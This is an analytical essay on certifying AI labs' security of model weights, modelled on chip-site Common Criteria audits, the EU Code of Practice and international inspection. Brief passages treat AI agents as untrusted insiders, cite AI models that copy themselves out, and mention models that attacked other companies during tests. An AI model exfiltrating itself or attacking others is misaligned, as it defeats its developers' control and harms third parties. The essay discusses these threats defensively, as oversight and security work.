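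The definition could easily be stretched to cover the theft of model weights, though. The same guidance describes a harmful action as one that affects the properties that give an asset its value, and much of the value of weights comes from their secrecy. The Joint Interpretation Library counts as assets whatever the product's owner presumably values, including the product in any form and the data that customers supply for it. Sites that load keys into SIM cards also already protect something for which the harm lies entirely in its being stolen.

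Example AI could therefore state in its SST that keeping the weights secret is an end in itself, and most of the controls would stay the same. Deciding how much risk to accept is harder. A chip can have defences that still work after its layout leaks, and ANSSI lets some manufacturers assume such a leak and rate the chip accordingly. Copied weights have no such protection unless the copy is encrypted. A lab should therefore need better protection than a chip plant to pass, but nobody has worked out how much better.

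### When nothing is delivered

ALC covers a product until delivery, after which a passport chip has to protect itself. But a model that customers use over the internet stays on servers the lab controls, where it is probably more exposed than it was during training. If the lab treated the model's public release as delivery, it could argue that ALC doesn't cover the serving cages.

The best answer to that argument is the wording of ALC_DVS, which requires evidence that a site follows its security measures during "development and maintenance". A lab that keeps correcting and updating a model is still maintaining it. Example AI avoids the dispute by stating in its life-cycle model that delivery never takes place. This wouldn't work for a model that a customer runs on its own premises, because the lab then delivers the weights to the customer. A certificate for the lab's site can't cover what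 the customer does with them.

Customer access is another difficulty. The Joint Interpretation Library prohibits remote access to networks that handle critical material. It defines remote access as a network connection to a data processing system from outside both the logical and the physical security environment. A customer's connection from home seems to fit that definition, so under a literal reading Example AI couldn't serve its model.

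The lab could reply that customers connect only to a gateway in a buffer zone, a part of the network that the MSSR already allows for outside services. The gateway would pass text to and from the model, and no customer could log in to the machines behind it. This reading is sensible, but it relies on the gateway being secure, and an attacker can send it as many questions as the lab permits. A revised rule should state this exception and its conditions, so that each evaluator doesn't have to decide alone.

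### Two ways to rate an attacker

Example AI claims to withstand "high attack potential", but it isn't clear what this means for an AI lab, because there is no agreed way to convert between attack potential and RAND's categories of attacker.

An insider can rank very differently on the Common Criteria and RAND scales. Suppose an engineer with full access copies the weights to a drive in 17 minutes. The attack takes little time, ordinary equipment and no rare skill, so it would score low on most of the five Common Criteria factors, yet RAND ranks such an insider with crime syndicates. A reader who assumed that "high" covers everything up to a particular RAND category could badly overestimate or underestimate what it covers.

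The SST partly solves this, because the Common Criteria guidance lets an operator use it to describe an attacker's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. Example AI could copy RAND's description of a state operation that has 100 people, a year and $10 million. The evaluator would then know which attacker to consider, but not how to score the defences against it.

Someone outside the lab, such as a regulator or a large customer, would also have to set the minimum strength of attacker that the lab must claim to withstand. A chip plant has to assume a strong enough attacker because each chip's evaluator later checks the plant's claim. Models don't go through a later evaluation like this, so Example AI could claim to withstand only a lone hobbyist and still receive a valid certificate.

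### A two-year certificate in a lab that changes monthly

A site certificate lasts about two years. In that time, a lab may release several models, move its research to a new cluster and rent thousands more servers. If the lab made one change a month that was major enough to require a new certification, it would need 24 new certifications over the two years.

However, most of these changes needn't count. A foundry regularly starts making new chips without losing its certificate, because the evaluator examined its procedures rather than a particular chip. Under the Common Criteria guidance, an operator sorts its future products into types and explains how each type gets its own life cycle. Example AI could define one type for models that customers use, another for internal models and a third for small experiments. It would then handle each new model under rules that the evaluator had already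 seen.

This doesn't help with changes to the site itself. A new hall, a new cloud provider or a faster outgoing connection would alter what the evaluator inspected. A new model can also undo an earlier result. If Example AI passed the timing rule with a one-terabyte model and then trained an equally good one of 100 gigabytes, a thief could copy it at 10 megabits per second in 22 hours instead of 9.3 days. An eight-hour reaction would still meet ALC_OUT.1, but a 12-hour one no longer would.

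The SST could list the changes that the lab must report to the certification body before making them. This is more practical than giving the certificate a shorter validity period, because it would then expire on a fixed date whether or not anything had changed. But it depends on the lab's honesty between visits, and a lab in a hurry to start a training run has a reason to classify a major change as minor.

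### Agents inside the boundary

The Common Criteria guidance includes "computer processes" in its list of possible attackers, so an SST can name an AI agent as a threat without any change to the method. BSI edited that list in 2007, almost certainly without AI agents in mind.

Some of the MSSR's account rules also fit. Each user must have a personal identifier, and a shared account needs approval and a named person responsible for it. Example AI could give every agent its own account and every account a human owner, so the logs show which agent did what. Privileges must match what the user needs. An agent that tidies up code, for example, doesn't need to read weights.

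The rules on software are harder to apply. The Joint Interpretation Library prohibits unauthorised programs on a site's computers, but an agent may write and run hundreds of new programs in a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. The closest existing rule covers mobile code, meaning programs that arrive from other systems. A site must block such code unless it runs under a defined security policy. A lab could treat every program an agent writes the same way and run it in a sealed environment with no route to the weights.

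A lab can't decide whether to trust an agent the way it does an employee, because background checks don't work on agents. It can test an agent more thoroughly than an employee, by putting the same agent through a thousand situations to see whether it ever tries to gain more access, but the agent may behave differently in real work. Until evaluators have a reliable test, the safest approach is to treat every agent as an outsider, even though it works inside the lab.

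### Leaving out the weak part

Suppose Example AI's researchers also keep copies of the weights in Hall A, where security is poor. The lab could draw the boundary around Hall B, pass the evaluation and advertise the certificate. The certificate would be accurate, but a thief could still steal the weights from Hall A.

Chip makers can draw narrow boundaries too, but they gain little from it, because the evaluator who later assesses the chip has to account for every site it passed through, including those without a certificate. Nobody does this for a model, so no later evaluation would cover what an AI lab's site certificate left out. This may be the most serious objection to using the method unchanged.

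To fix this, the site boundary would have to include every place that holds a usable copy of the weights, or the certificate would have to list that place as an exclusion. The evaluator could start from the asset inventory, then look for large files in places that the lab claims hold no copy, such as Hall A, and compare the network's records of big transfers with the inventory. The evaluator could still miss an employee's secret copy, but the lab could no longer leave out a whole building without telling its customers.

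Example AI's certificate would then need a front page with more on it than the Dresden foundry's:

| Item | Entry on the invented certificate |
|---|---|
| Models covered | All models that customers use, and all internal models above a stated size |
| Places with copies | Hall B and cages 4 and 5 |
| Places with copies but not covered | None declared, and none found in a search of Hall A |
| Attacker | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million |
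| Timing rule | Passed in an unannounced test, for the smallest model covered |
| Not covered | Theft through customers' questions; copies on customers' premises |
| AI agents | Evaluated as untrusted users |
| Changes that require a new evaluation | A new location, a new cloud provider, or a faster outgoing connection |

The entry for the timing rule gives a result but no speeds or reaction times, because a thief could use those to plan a transfer that stays just below the limit. Customers would have to trust the evaluator's arithmetic, but they would at least know that someone had tried to get a file out.

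## Who audits the security of AI labs now?

No AI lab is known to hold a certificate like Example AI's. Outside auditors examine labs, mostly because business customers ask for it, and they audit the services those customers buy. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require a lab to answer questions about how it protects its models.

### Certificates that labs already hold

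For its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model), Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2. OpenAI holds the same three and several more. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the scope of most of them, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products dated 28 July, adds the government ones:

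| Certificate or report | What it concerns | Scope at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | How a company manages information security | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| ISO 27701 | How it manages personal data | The same three |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether its controls worked over a period | The API and ChatGPT business products |
| ISO 42001 | How it manages the development and use of AI | Consumer and business products and models |
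| PCI DSS | Protection of payment data | The parts of ChatGPT that handle payments |
| CSA STAR Level 1 | Security of cloud services | The API and ChatGPT business products |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for American federal agencies | Special versions of ChatGPT and the API |

In this table, STAR means a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, not the site technical audit report. OpenAI writes that the registry has "evaluated" its services, but the badge on the same page labels Level 1 a self-assessment.

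As with a site certificate, a reader has to check what OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers, and OpenAI's pages differ on this. One page limits it to three services. The July table lists six products as covered by all three of its commercial frameworks, including ISO 27001. Among the six are the programming assistant Codex and a version of ChatGPT for hospitals. The pages probably differ because the table is more recent. A customer who needs to be sure can check the certificate, which is public on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

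Both pages describe the scope mainly by product, and neither lists a training cluster, a research network or an office. An ISO 27001 certificate can list locations, as NXP's did for about 50 of them.

### What these audits test

ISO 27001 lists 93 controls, but a company can leave out any that its own risk assessment doesn't call for, as long as it explains why. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to Salesforce's compliance page *ISO 27001*. Auditors therefore inspect a lab with this certificate more often than evaluators have to inspect a certified chip plant.

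SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. A company describes its own controls, and an audit firm gives an opinion on them against broad criteria such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the one before covered the preceding six months. Customers with an account can read the latest report, but the public can't.

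Suppose one of a lab's controls is to close people's accounts within a day of their leaving. The auditor picks 25 people who left during the year and compares the date each person left with the date their account was closed. A one-day site visit can't easily provide this evidence. But a thief needs only one open account, and if the lab was late in closing 4% of leavers' accounts, a sample of 25 would miss every late case 36% of the time (0.96²⁵).

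These audits do not necessarily test whether a state could steal the weights, because under both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 the company largely decides which threats to plan for. A lab could plan for an intelligence agency and have an auditor check the result, but it could receive the same certificate if it planned only for criminals. OpenAI says it is committed to protecting its models as well as its customers' data, but its descriptions of the certificates mention neither weights nor state attackers.

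The audits still provide some evidence about the security of model weights, because the servers that answer customers' questions have to hold a copy of the model. If an auditor finds careless access rules on those servers, both the customers' data and the model are at risk. Training clusters hold the newest models, often before any customer has used them, but nothing in the published scopes shows that an auditor has examined one.

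OpenAI's *Security Measures*, part of its contract terms, follows the same pattern. OpenAI promises an annual review by an independent auditor and annual penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but these tests cover "the Services". Customers can ask for summaries of both.

ISO 42001 comes closest to covering the model itself, since OpenAI's certificate includes its models as well as its products. But it is a standard for managing AI responsibly, so theft is at most one of many risks it addresses. Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate came from Schellman, a company accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Schellman issues certificates itself, with no equivalent of BSI to read its report on each client first. The accreditation board checks whether Schellman is competent in general.

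FedRAMP is the most demanding on paper, because the American government publishes the security requirements for each level. It is meant to protect the government's data in cloud services. Texas has a similar programme, TX-RAMP. Its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) for Claude for Enterprise describes the service as running in an environment that had already been through a SOC 2 assessment, which suggests that labs, like chip makers, reuse audits.

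### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the code's safety and security chapter.

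A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which lists the attackers its security must withstand. This corresponds to the attack potential in a Site Security Target. The lab chooses the attackers, but it must include outsiders who don't work for a state, which the code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. That definition almost exactly matches RAND's category OC3. The lab must also include insiders and any "other expected threat actors". The lab decides, at least at first, whether a foreign intelligence agency is an expected attacker.

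The definition of an insider is broad, covering senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who got themselves hired, and AI models that copy themselves out. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of May 2025, which excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic may well have given the Commission a different security goal. The lab's full report on the model would settle this, but it goes to the Commission's AI Office and not to the public.

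The security measures fill about two pages. They consist of 25 objectives, each with one or more measures. For most of them, a signatory can substitute other measures if these achieve the same objective and it justifies the choice in its report. The MSSR works the same way, so the comparison is mostly one of detail:

| Subject | MSSR, for chip sites | EU code, for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the secret | An inventory with each asset's location, format and backups | A registry of every device and location that stores weights |
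| Entry to buildings | Walls that outlast the guards' reaction time; a log of every attempt to enter | Necessary staff only; regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |
| Encryption | Required on portable media with classified data | At least 256-bit security, with keys in a dedicated chip |
| Outgoing data | Logged in some high-security areas | Limits on output suggested as one way to harden access |
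| Destruction | Particle sizes for paper, chips and drives | No measure |
| AI models as insiders | Not covered | Sandboxes that isolate models |

The code covers subjects specific to AI better than the MSSR does, but it is much weaker on the security of buildings, where an evaluator would have little to measure. "As appropriate" also appears five times in those two pages, including in the measures on confidential computing and on break-in attempts by hired specialists.

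Most of the measures for weights apply to "unreleased" models. The word is better read as covering any model whose weights the public can't download, because the commitment itself runs until the weights are publicly available or securely deleted. A lab might instead read it as covering only models that no customer can use yet, which would leave out everything the lab sells. A lab doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since there would be little reason to steal it.

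### Who checks the lab under the code

AI labs mostly audit their own security. The code requires independent outside reviews of security only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and it doesn't name anyone other than the lab to decide whether that's the case. A large lab with a good security team could reasonably conclude that it never needs an outside review.

This is odd, because the code normally requires outside evaluators for tests of the model's behaviour. A lab can do without them only if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. An outsider therefore usually tests whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, but the lab may be the only one to test how easily the model could be stolen.

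Under the code, any outsiders a lab hires must have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. A testing company that earned much of its income from the lab would presumably not qualify. The same rule, applied to chip plants, could exclude an evaluator with one very large client.

The AI Office checks labs' security by reading their reports. By the time a model goes on the market, the lab must give the office a report that describes the Security Goal, every security measure and how the measures meet the goal. The lab must include any outside security reviews that confidentiality allows it to share. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. If 5 to 15 labs each have one such model, the office will receive roughly 10 to 30 updates a year. The public gets a summary with sensitive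 details removed, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The rules for reporting thefts are stricter than any described so far for chip sites. A lab has five days to tell the AI Office after learning that a model was involved in a serious security breach, including the theft of its weights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Newspapers reported the intrusion at NXP more than three years after it ended. Under a rule like this, a regulator would have learned of it sooner, though the public might not have.

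### Questions from Brussels

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't list a right to inspect data centres.

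The Commission used the first power within weeks, but accounts of what it did differ. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right for all of them, since Borak reported them three days earlier. It also describes two sets of requests. One required the 30-odd companies to explain their training data and their compliance with copyright law, and the other asked an undisclosed number of developers about security. If this account is right, the Commission may have asked only a handful of labs how they protect their models.

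OpenAI and Anthropic are the two known recipients of the requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report of 9 October, quotes EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that both had to answer, along with several Chinese companies. The requests followed incidents in which the labs' models attacked other companies during tests.

The Commission's security questions are similar to what a site audit covers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wants evidence of how labs prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. Nemko sells certification services, so it benefits from making the requests sound serious, but Mondaq also mentions safeguards against physical, human and AI-related risks.

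A request for information makes a lab describe its own security under threat of a fine for a false or misleading answer. The fine is a strong reason to be accurate about anything the Commission could later check, but a weaker one for things that only a visitor would notice, such as a fire door that staff prop open. The person writing the answer may not know about those. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, which might reveal what a thief could do with it but not how easily someone could steal it. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 notes that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

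American rules are moving towards outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would be more frequent than the inspections behind a site certificate. How much the audits reveal about security will depend on the standard auditors must apply. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a lab can leave it without breaking the law.

### Certifying an organisation

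The EU's certification schemes were designed for products, services and processes. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, which would replace the 2019 act and allow a scheme for the "cyber posture of entities", meaning how well an organisation as a whole protects itself. This is the official plan closest to site certification.

The Commission argues that a company covered by several EU security laws has to prove much the same thing to several authorities, and that one certificate could serve for all of them. Chip makers already avoid similar repetition by reusing one audit across products. Certification would remain voluntary.

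The scheme would start with organisations covered by NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of critical infrastructure. These include cloud and data centre providers, so the company that rents servers to an AI lab could be eligible before the lab is. Example AI, for instance, could then ask its cloud provider for a posture certificate instead of sending its own evaluator to check the doors around cages 4 and 5. It would still need an evaluator for its own staff, keys and networks.

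A posture certificate also covers a whole entity, usually a company, while a site certificate can cover a single floor of a building. The wider scope makes it harder for a lab to leave out a badly protected area, but an assessment of thousands of employees may provide little information about the security of the few machines that hold the weights.

None of this is law yet. In late November 2026, after strong objections from China, the EU removed a clause that would have let it designate a whole country as a cyber threat. Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026) reports that the rest of the reform survived. After the act passes, someone still has to write the posture scheme, which could take a while. The EUCC, the first scheme under the 2019 act, wasn't adopted until 2024, and the Commission describes the current certification framework as "stalled".

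### Grading the audit

Other proposals start from the AI labs. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of both safety and security. The first two show how quickly the demands grow:

| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices |
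| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months at least |
| Access to models | Through the API, in several versions and settings | Deeper access, including the ability to remove safeguards and examine them |
| Access to the company | A limited amount of non-public information | Internal documents, past incidents, and interviews with security and other staff |

An auditor at AAL-1 could say very little about theft, because API access shows only what a customer sees, and a model's answers don't depend on how securely its weights are stored. At AAL-2, the auditor can ask security staff how they would notice a large transfer, and compare their answers with the company's documents and incident records. Some monitoring continues during the audit, which partly addresses the problem of a site changing after the inspectors leave. The access listed for AAL-2 covers systems, documents and people, but doesn't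 mention visits to data centres. Site visits are the main part of an evaluator's work at a chip plant.

A higher AAL means that the auditors are more confident in their conclusion. It doesn't mean that the lab is more secure. Readers have made the same mistake for years with the Common Criteria's EAL numbers, and they will probably make it again. RAND's security levels measure the other thing, the strength of the attacker that a lab can stop, so a useful audit result would need both. Two invented labs show why:

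| | Attackers it can probably stop | How thoroughly auditors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Professional hackers looking for easy targets (SL2) | AAL-2 |
| Lab B | Crime syndicates and most insiders (SL3) | AAL-1 |

Lab A was audited more thoroughly than Lab B but is less secure. A customer who saw only the AAL would therefore choose the less secure lab. A customer who saw only the security level would choose Lab B without knowing that its rating was based on a few weeks' work, mostly through the API.

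### Is there a public minimum?

The difference between these arrangements and site certification shows most clearly in one question. Can an outsider read, in advance and in detail, what a lab must do to pass? For chip sites the answer is yes, because the MSSR is both detailed and public. For the weights of an AI model it is mostly no:

| | Who examines security | How often | What outsiders see | Detailed public minimum for protecting weights |
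|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | An accredited company | Every year | The certificate | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An audit firm | For OpenAI, most recently a report covering 12 months | Customers can read the report | No |
| EU code | The lab, with the AI Office reading its report | Before release, then usually every six months for top models | A summary, where needed | Partly: two pages of objectives and measures |
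| EU information requests | The AI Office | When it chooses | Very little | No |
| Site certificate for a chip plant | An evaluator, under a certification body | About every two years | The certificate, and usually a report and a public SST | Does not apply; the MSSR is the equivalent for chips |

The proposals don't fill the gap. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on the new Cybersecurity Act describes certification as a formal evaluation by an independent, accredited body "against a defined standard", and nobody has yet defined a standard for an AI lab's security. Assurance levels specify how rigorous the audit must be, but not what a lab must do to pass it.

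A few existing documents could develop into a minimum security standard. Soon after the EU code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "minimum standard of practice". That is a fair description of its provisions on safety testing, but it overstates the two pages on security. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary too, and is meant to feed into an international standard with baseline requirements. It covers AI in general, and its introduction focuses more on attacks that corrupt or mislead a model than on theft. RAND's lists and the SL5 Task Force's draft are much more specific about protecting weights, but RAND didn't intend its lists as a compliance standard, and the draft is preliminary.

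### The case for a fixed minimum, and the case against

Without a fixed minimum, the company under audit has a large say in what it must prove. Under ISO 27001 it assesses its own risks, under SOC 2 it describes its own controls, and under the EU code it writes its own Security Goal. An honest lab may still set itself demanding requirements, but a lab short of money or time can set weaker ones and still pass, and outsiders will see no difference in the certificate.

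A written minimum also helps the auditor. There are few labs, and they are rich, so an auditor who loses one as a client may not find another. The auditor can more easily fail such a client's server room by citing a rule that requires an alarm than by relying on their own judgment. The card industry drew up the MSSR for a similar reason.

A list of requirements sometimes turns security into box-ticking, which is the usual objection to having one. A site that has to review its logs every month can have someone sign a form every month without reading them. Staff and money go to the items on the list, and an attacker looks for whatever isn't on it. Careless auditing causes this at least as much as lists do. Even without a public minimum, auditors can tick boxes on a list that the company wrote.

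The harder problem is that security requirements go out of date. Parts of the MSSR already have, and AI labs change faster than chip plants. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code asked the Commission to update it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Even two years is a long time in this field. Minimum requirements written in early 2024 could easily have left out AI agents as insiders, and a lab that did only what they required would now have no rules for these agents, which are some of its busiest users.

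The people who know enough about securing a training cluster to write such a standard mostly work for the labs or their suppliers. Card makers helped write the MSSR, and it is still strict enough to cost a foundry millions. But their customers, such as banks and governments, insisted on strict rules. Most of an AI lab's customers care more about their own data than about the lab's weights, so a regulator would have to insist on strict rules for protecting the weights.

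The case for a minimum seems stronger, provided that it sets the required results and lets labs choose the equipment. A fixed cap on the speed of an outgoing connection can become too loose when a lab trains a smaller model, and someone then has to notice and rewrite the rule. A rule tied to the size of the smallest protected model, like Example AI's invented ALC_OUT.1, doesn't need rewriting. The minimum should also set how strong an attacker labs must defend against, because that is the choice a lab has most reason to make in its own favour.

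Under the EU code, each signatory already has to tell the AI Office how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example. Within a few rounds of reports, the office should know which of RAND's measures every leading lab already has, and it could publish those as a first minimum standard without naming any lab.

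## Could one state rely on another's certificate of an AI lab?

European bodies already certify workplaces in other countries, including China. On 27 May 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified a smartcard software office in Beijing (*Giesecke+Devrient Development Center China*, 2025). The office belongs to the Chinese subsidiary of the German card maker Giesecke+Devrient (G+D).

### Half a floor in Beijing

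The site takes up half a floor of a building in Chaoyang District. Staff there write and test operating systems and applications for smartcards, and can share projects with G+D offices in Munich, Barcelona and Pune.

The Chinese subsidiary applied for the certificate, and a French testing company, SERMA Safety & Security, carried out the evaluation. According to ANSSI (2025), the office meets every requirement of the MSSR, version 3.1, and four requirements from the ALC class, including ALC_DVS.2. The audit is valid until 28 September 2027. ANSSI sets that date two and a half years after the visit, so SERMA's auditors were probably in Beijing in late March 2025.

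In the public version of its Site Security Target (SST), Giesecke+Devrient (2025) assumes attackers with high attack potential and lists six threats. It adapted them from a 2009 Eurosmart template, which probably explains why they resemble the threats in Sii's SST for Gdańsk. The six include two kinds of burglar, a remote hacker, and an attacker who bribes or blackmails "one or more employees". This last threat is slightly broader than its equivalent in the SSTs described earlier, where the attacker wins over a single employee.

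None of the six attackers is a government. If the Chinese authorities could order the office to hand over its source code, mantraps and hiring checks wouldn't stop them. How much code they could get depends on where it is stored, which the SST leaves unclear. It places the version control system's databases in Munich, but later places the source code on servers in "the site's central computer centre".

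G+D removed three things from the public version:

- the argument that the security measures are enough to counter each threat;
- the explanation of how the physical access controls stop burglars and unauthorised staff;
- the table that links the office's internal documents to the requirements.

SERMA's evaluation report and STAR are private, as usual, so an outsider knows that SERMA was satisfied but not what convinced it.

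### Other certified sites abroad

On the same day, ANSSI certified a G+D smartcard factory in central China, as ANSSI's *Giesecke+Devrient (China) Technologies Co., Ltd. Huangshi Branch* (2025) shows. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre certified another G+D plant, in Nanchang, according to the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025). A site doesn't need a foreign parent company either, since the two Hua Hong factories in Wuxi that ANSSI certified belong to a Chinese company. SERMA evaluated those factories too.

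Germany's BSI does the same elsewhere in Asia. In Singapore, a German testing company inspected the factories of GlobalFoundries, an American company, on BSI's behalf. BSI's certificate for the site has since expired, so anyone who wants to rely on it now has to look for a renewal. BSI's list of Common Criteria site certificates also includes a Samsung factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, certified on 17 March 2025. The site's name limits the certificate to "building/line V1, MR2", so it doesn't cover everything Samsung does in Hwaseong.

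### Why these sites let foreign inspectors in

A site like the Beijing office wants work on products that need Common Criteria certificates, many of them for European customers. It invites the evaluator and defines the boundary of what is evaluated. If it loses the certificate, it may lose business. The host government only has to let the auditors in, and it has little reason to refuse when the site makes bank cards.

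Who owns the secrets matters even more. Much of what the Beijing office protects belongs to a German group and its customers. A French auditor who finds a weak door there is helping a European company, and the staff have no reason to suspect the auditor of wanting the code.

Most of this changes when one state inspects a rival's AI lab:

| | Card office in Beijing | AI lab in a rival state |
|---|---|---|
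| Who wants the inspection | The office, to win business | The rival state |
| Whose secrets are inside | Largely the parent company's and its customers' | The lab's own, which the rival might like to have |
| Penalty for failing | No certificate, and less business | None, unless an agreement provides for one |
| Who learns the weak points | A testing company and a certification body | A foreign government that could exploit them |
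| Host's intelligence service | Not among the listed threats | A possible thief, or a user with legal access |

A rival might still want assurance about the lab's security, because a stolen model could reach criminals or a third state. But if its own spies can already get into the lab, better security would deprive it of a source of intelligence.

### What could go wrong

**The host may refuse inspection.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives two precedents. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. In nuclear arms control, inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of cheating. A refusal is weaker evidence of poor security, because a lab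 that takes security seriously has good reason to keep foreign officials out.

**The inspector may be a spy.** Some certification bodies are close to intelligence services. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre certified a factory in Mantes-la-Jolie, France, under the law that regulates Spain's National Intelligence Centre (Centro Criptológico Nacional, *Certificate CCN-CC-6/2023*, 2023). The French company that owns the factory requested the certification. American and Chinese labs would hardly invite bodies with the same legal basis from each other's countries. Even an honest inspector would learn where the servers are, who makes the firewalls and how many guards work at night.

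**The report may help a thief.** A STAR for the fictional Example AI might list as an open problem that staff need eight hours to cut off a suspicious transfer. A thief who knew that would steal the model in small parts, ending each transfer well before the eight hours were up. The report would also remain useful if relations between the two states worsened after the visit.

**The host's own government may take the weights.** This matters to the rival if, for example, the two states have agreed to limit military uses of AI. The lab might be under a secret legal order that it can't mention to inspectors. A certificate would therefore have to specify whether the host government counts as an attacker. If it does, probably no lab could pass, because that government controls the police and the courts. Otherwise, the certificate covers only other attackers, which is still somewhat useful to a rival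 that mainly fears criminals.

### What researchers have worked out

Research on verifying international AI agreements mostly concerns which models a state trains and runs, rather than how well its labs guard them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that their methods don't necessarily cover AI companies' general cybersecurity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces its rules at home, a question close to whether one state could trust another's certificate.

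Security appears in this literature mainly as a limit on inspection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for methods that don't compromise the AI system's own security. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show that one side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

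| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps signed records of its work | Capable attackers can probably defeat today's chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices reveal undeclared work | Imprecise |
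| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Hard for third parties to check |

Some of these could help with lab security. Baker and colleagues suggest chip features and network taps for security rules inside a computing cluster. They think whistleblowers are well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. If a lab claimed that two people approve all access to weights but nobody did this in practice, many researchers would know. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, for example, names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. Whistleblowers would be less likely to reveal a badly configured firewall, since perhaps only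 two administrators would know about it.

The best evidence that a lab is insecure is a successful break-in, but an intelligence agency that had broken in would want to keep it secret.

Researchers are fairly confident about physical inspections and less confident about technical verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspections could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It adds that Brundage and colleagues don't yet consider the highest of their four assurance levels feasible. That level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack,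 Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on what data centres compute as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

These ratings don't apply directly to security. In the inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe, visitors count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Both sides can agree on whether a chip is missing, but whether a lab could stop a skilled thief is a judgement, and an inspector who finds no weakness may have missed one.

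A state can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing poor physical security but only a 20% chance of noticing poor network security. A state that wanted to save money would neglect the network, and the inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching it.

The closest match to site certification is an agreement in which one state gives another knowledge or chips. Harack and colleagues think such agreements can be verified today, as long as the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. If a state stored a copy of its best model in an ally's data centre, it would be in much the same position as G+D in Beijing. Its inspectors would be protecting their own state's secret, and the ally would have accepted them as a condition of getting the model.

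### Five ways to check a rival's lab

Suppose Example AI is in one state and a rival state wants to know whether its weights are safe. The rival has roughly five options:

| Option | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the host's certificate | A national body claims to have checked the lab against a known standard | Whether it really did |
| Joint inspection teams | Doors, guards, network layout and staff behaviour on the day | Secret orders, hidden access and later changes |
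| A neutral evaluator | Much the same | The same, plus anything beyond the evaluator's expertise |
| Inspection with sensitive parts covered | Building security and the results of agreed tests | Whatever is under the covers |
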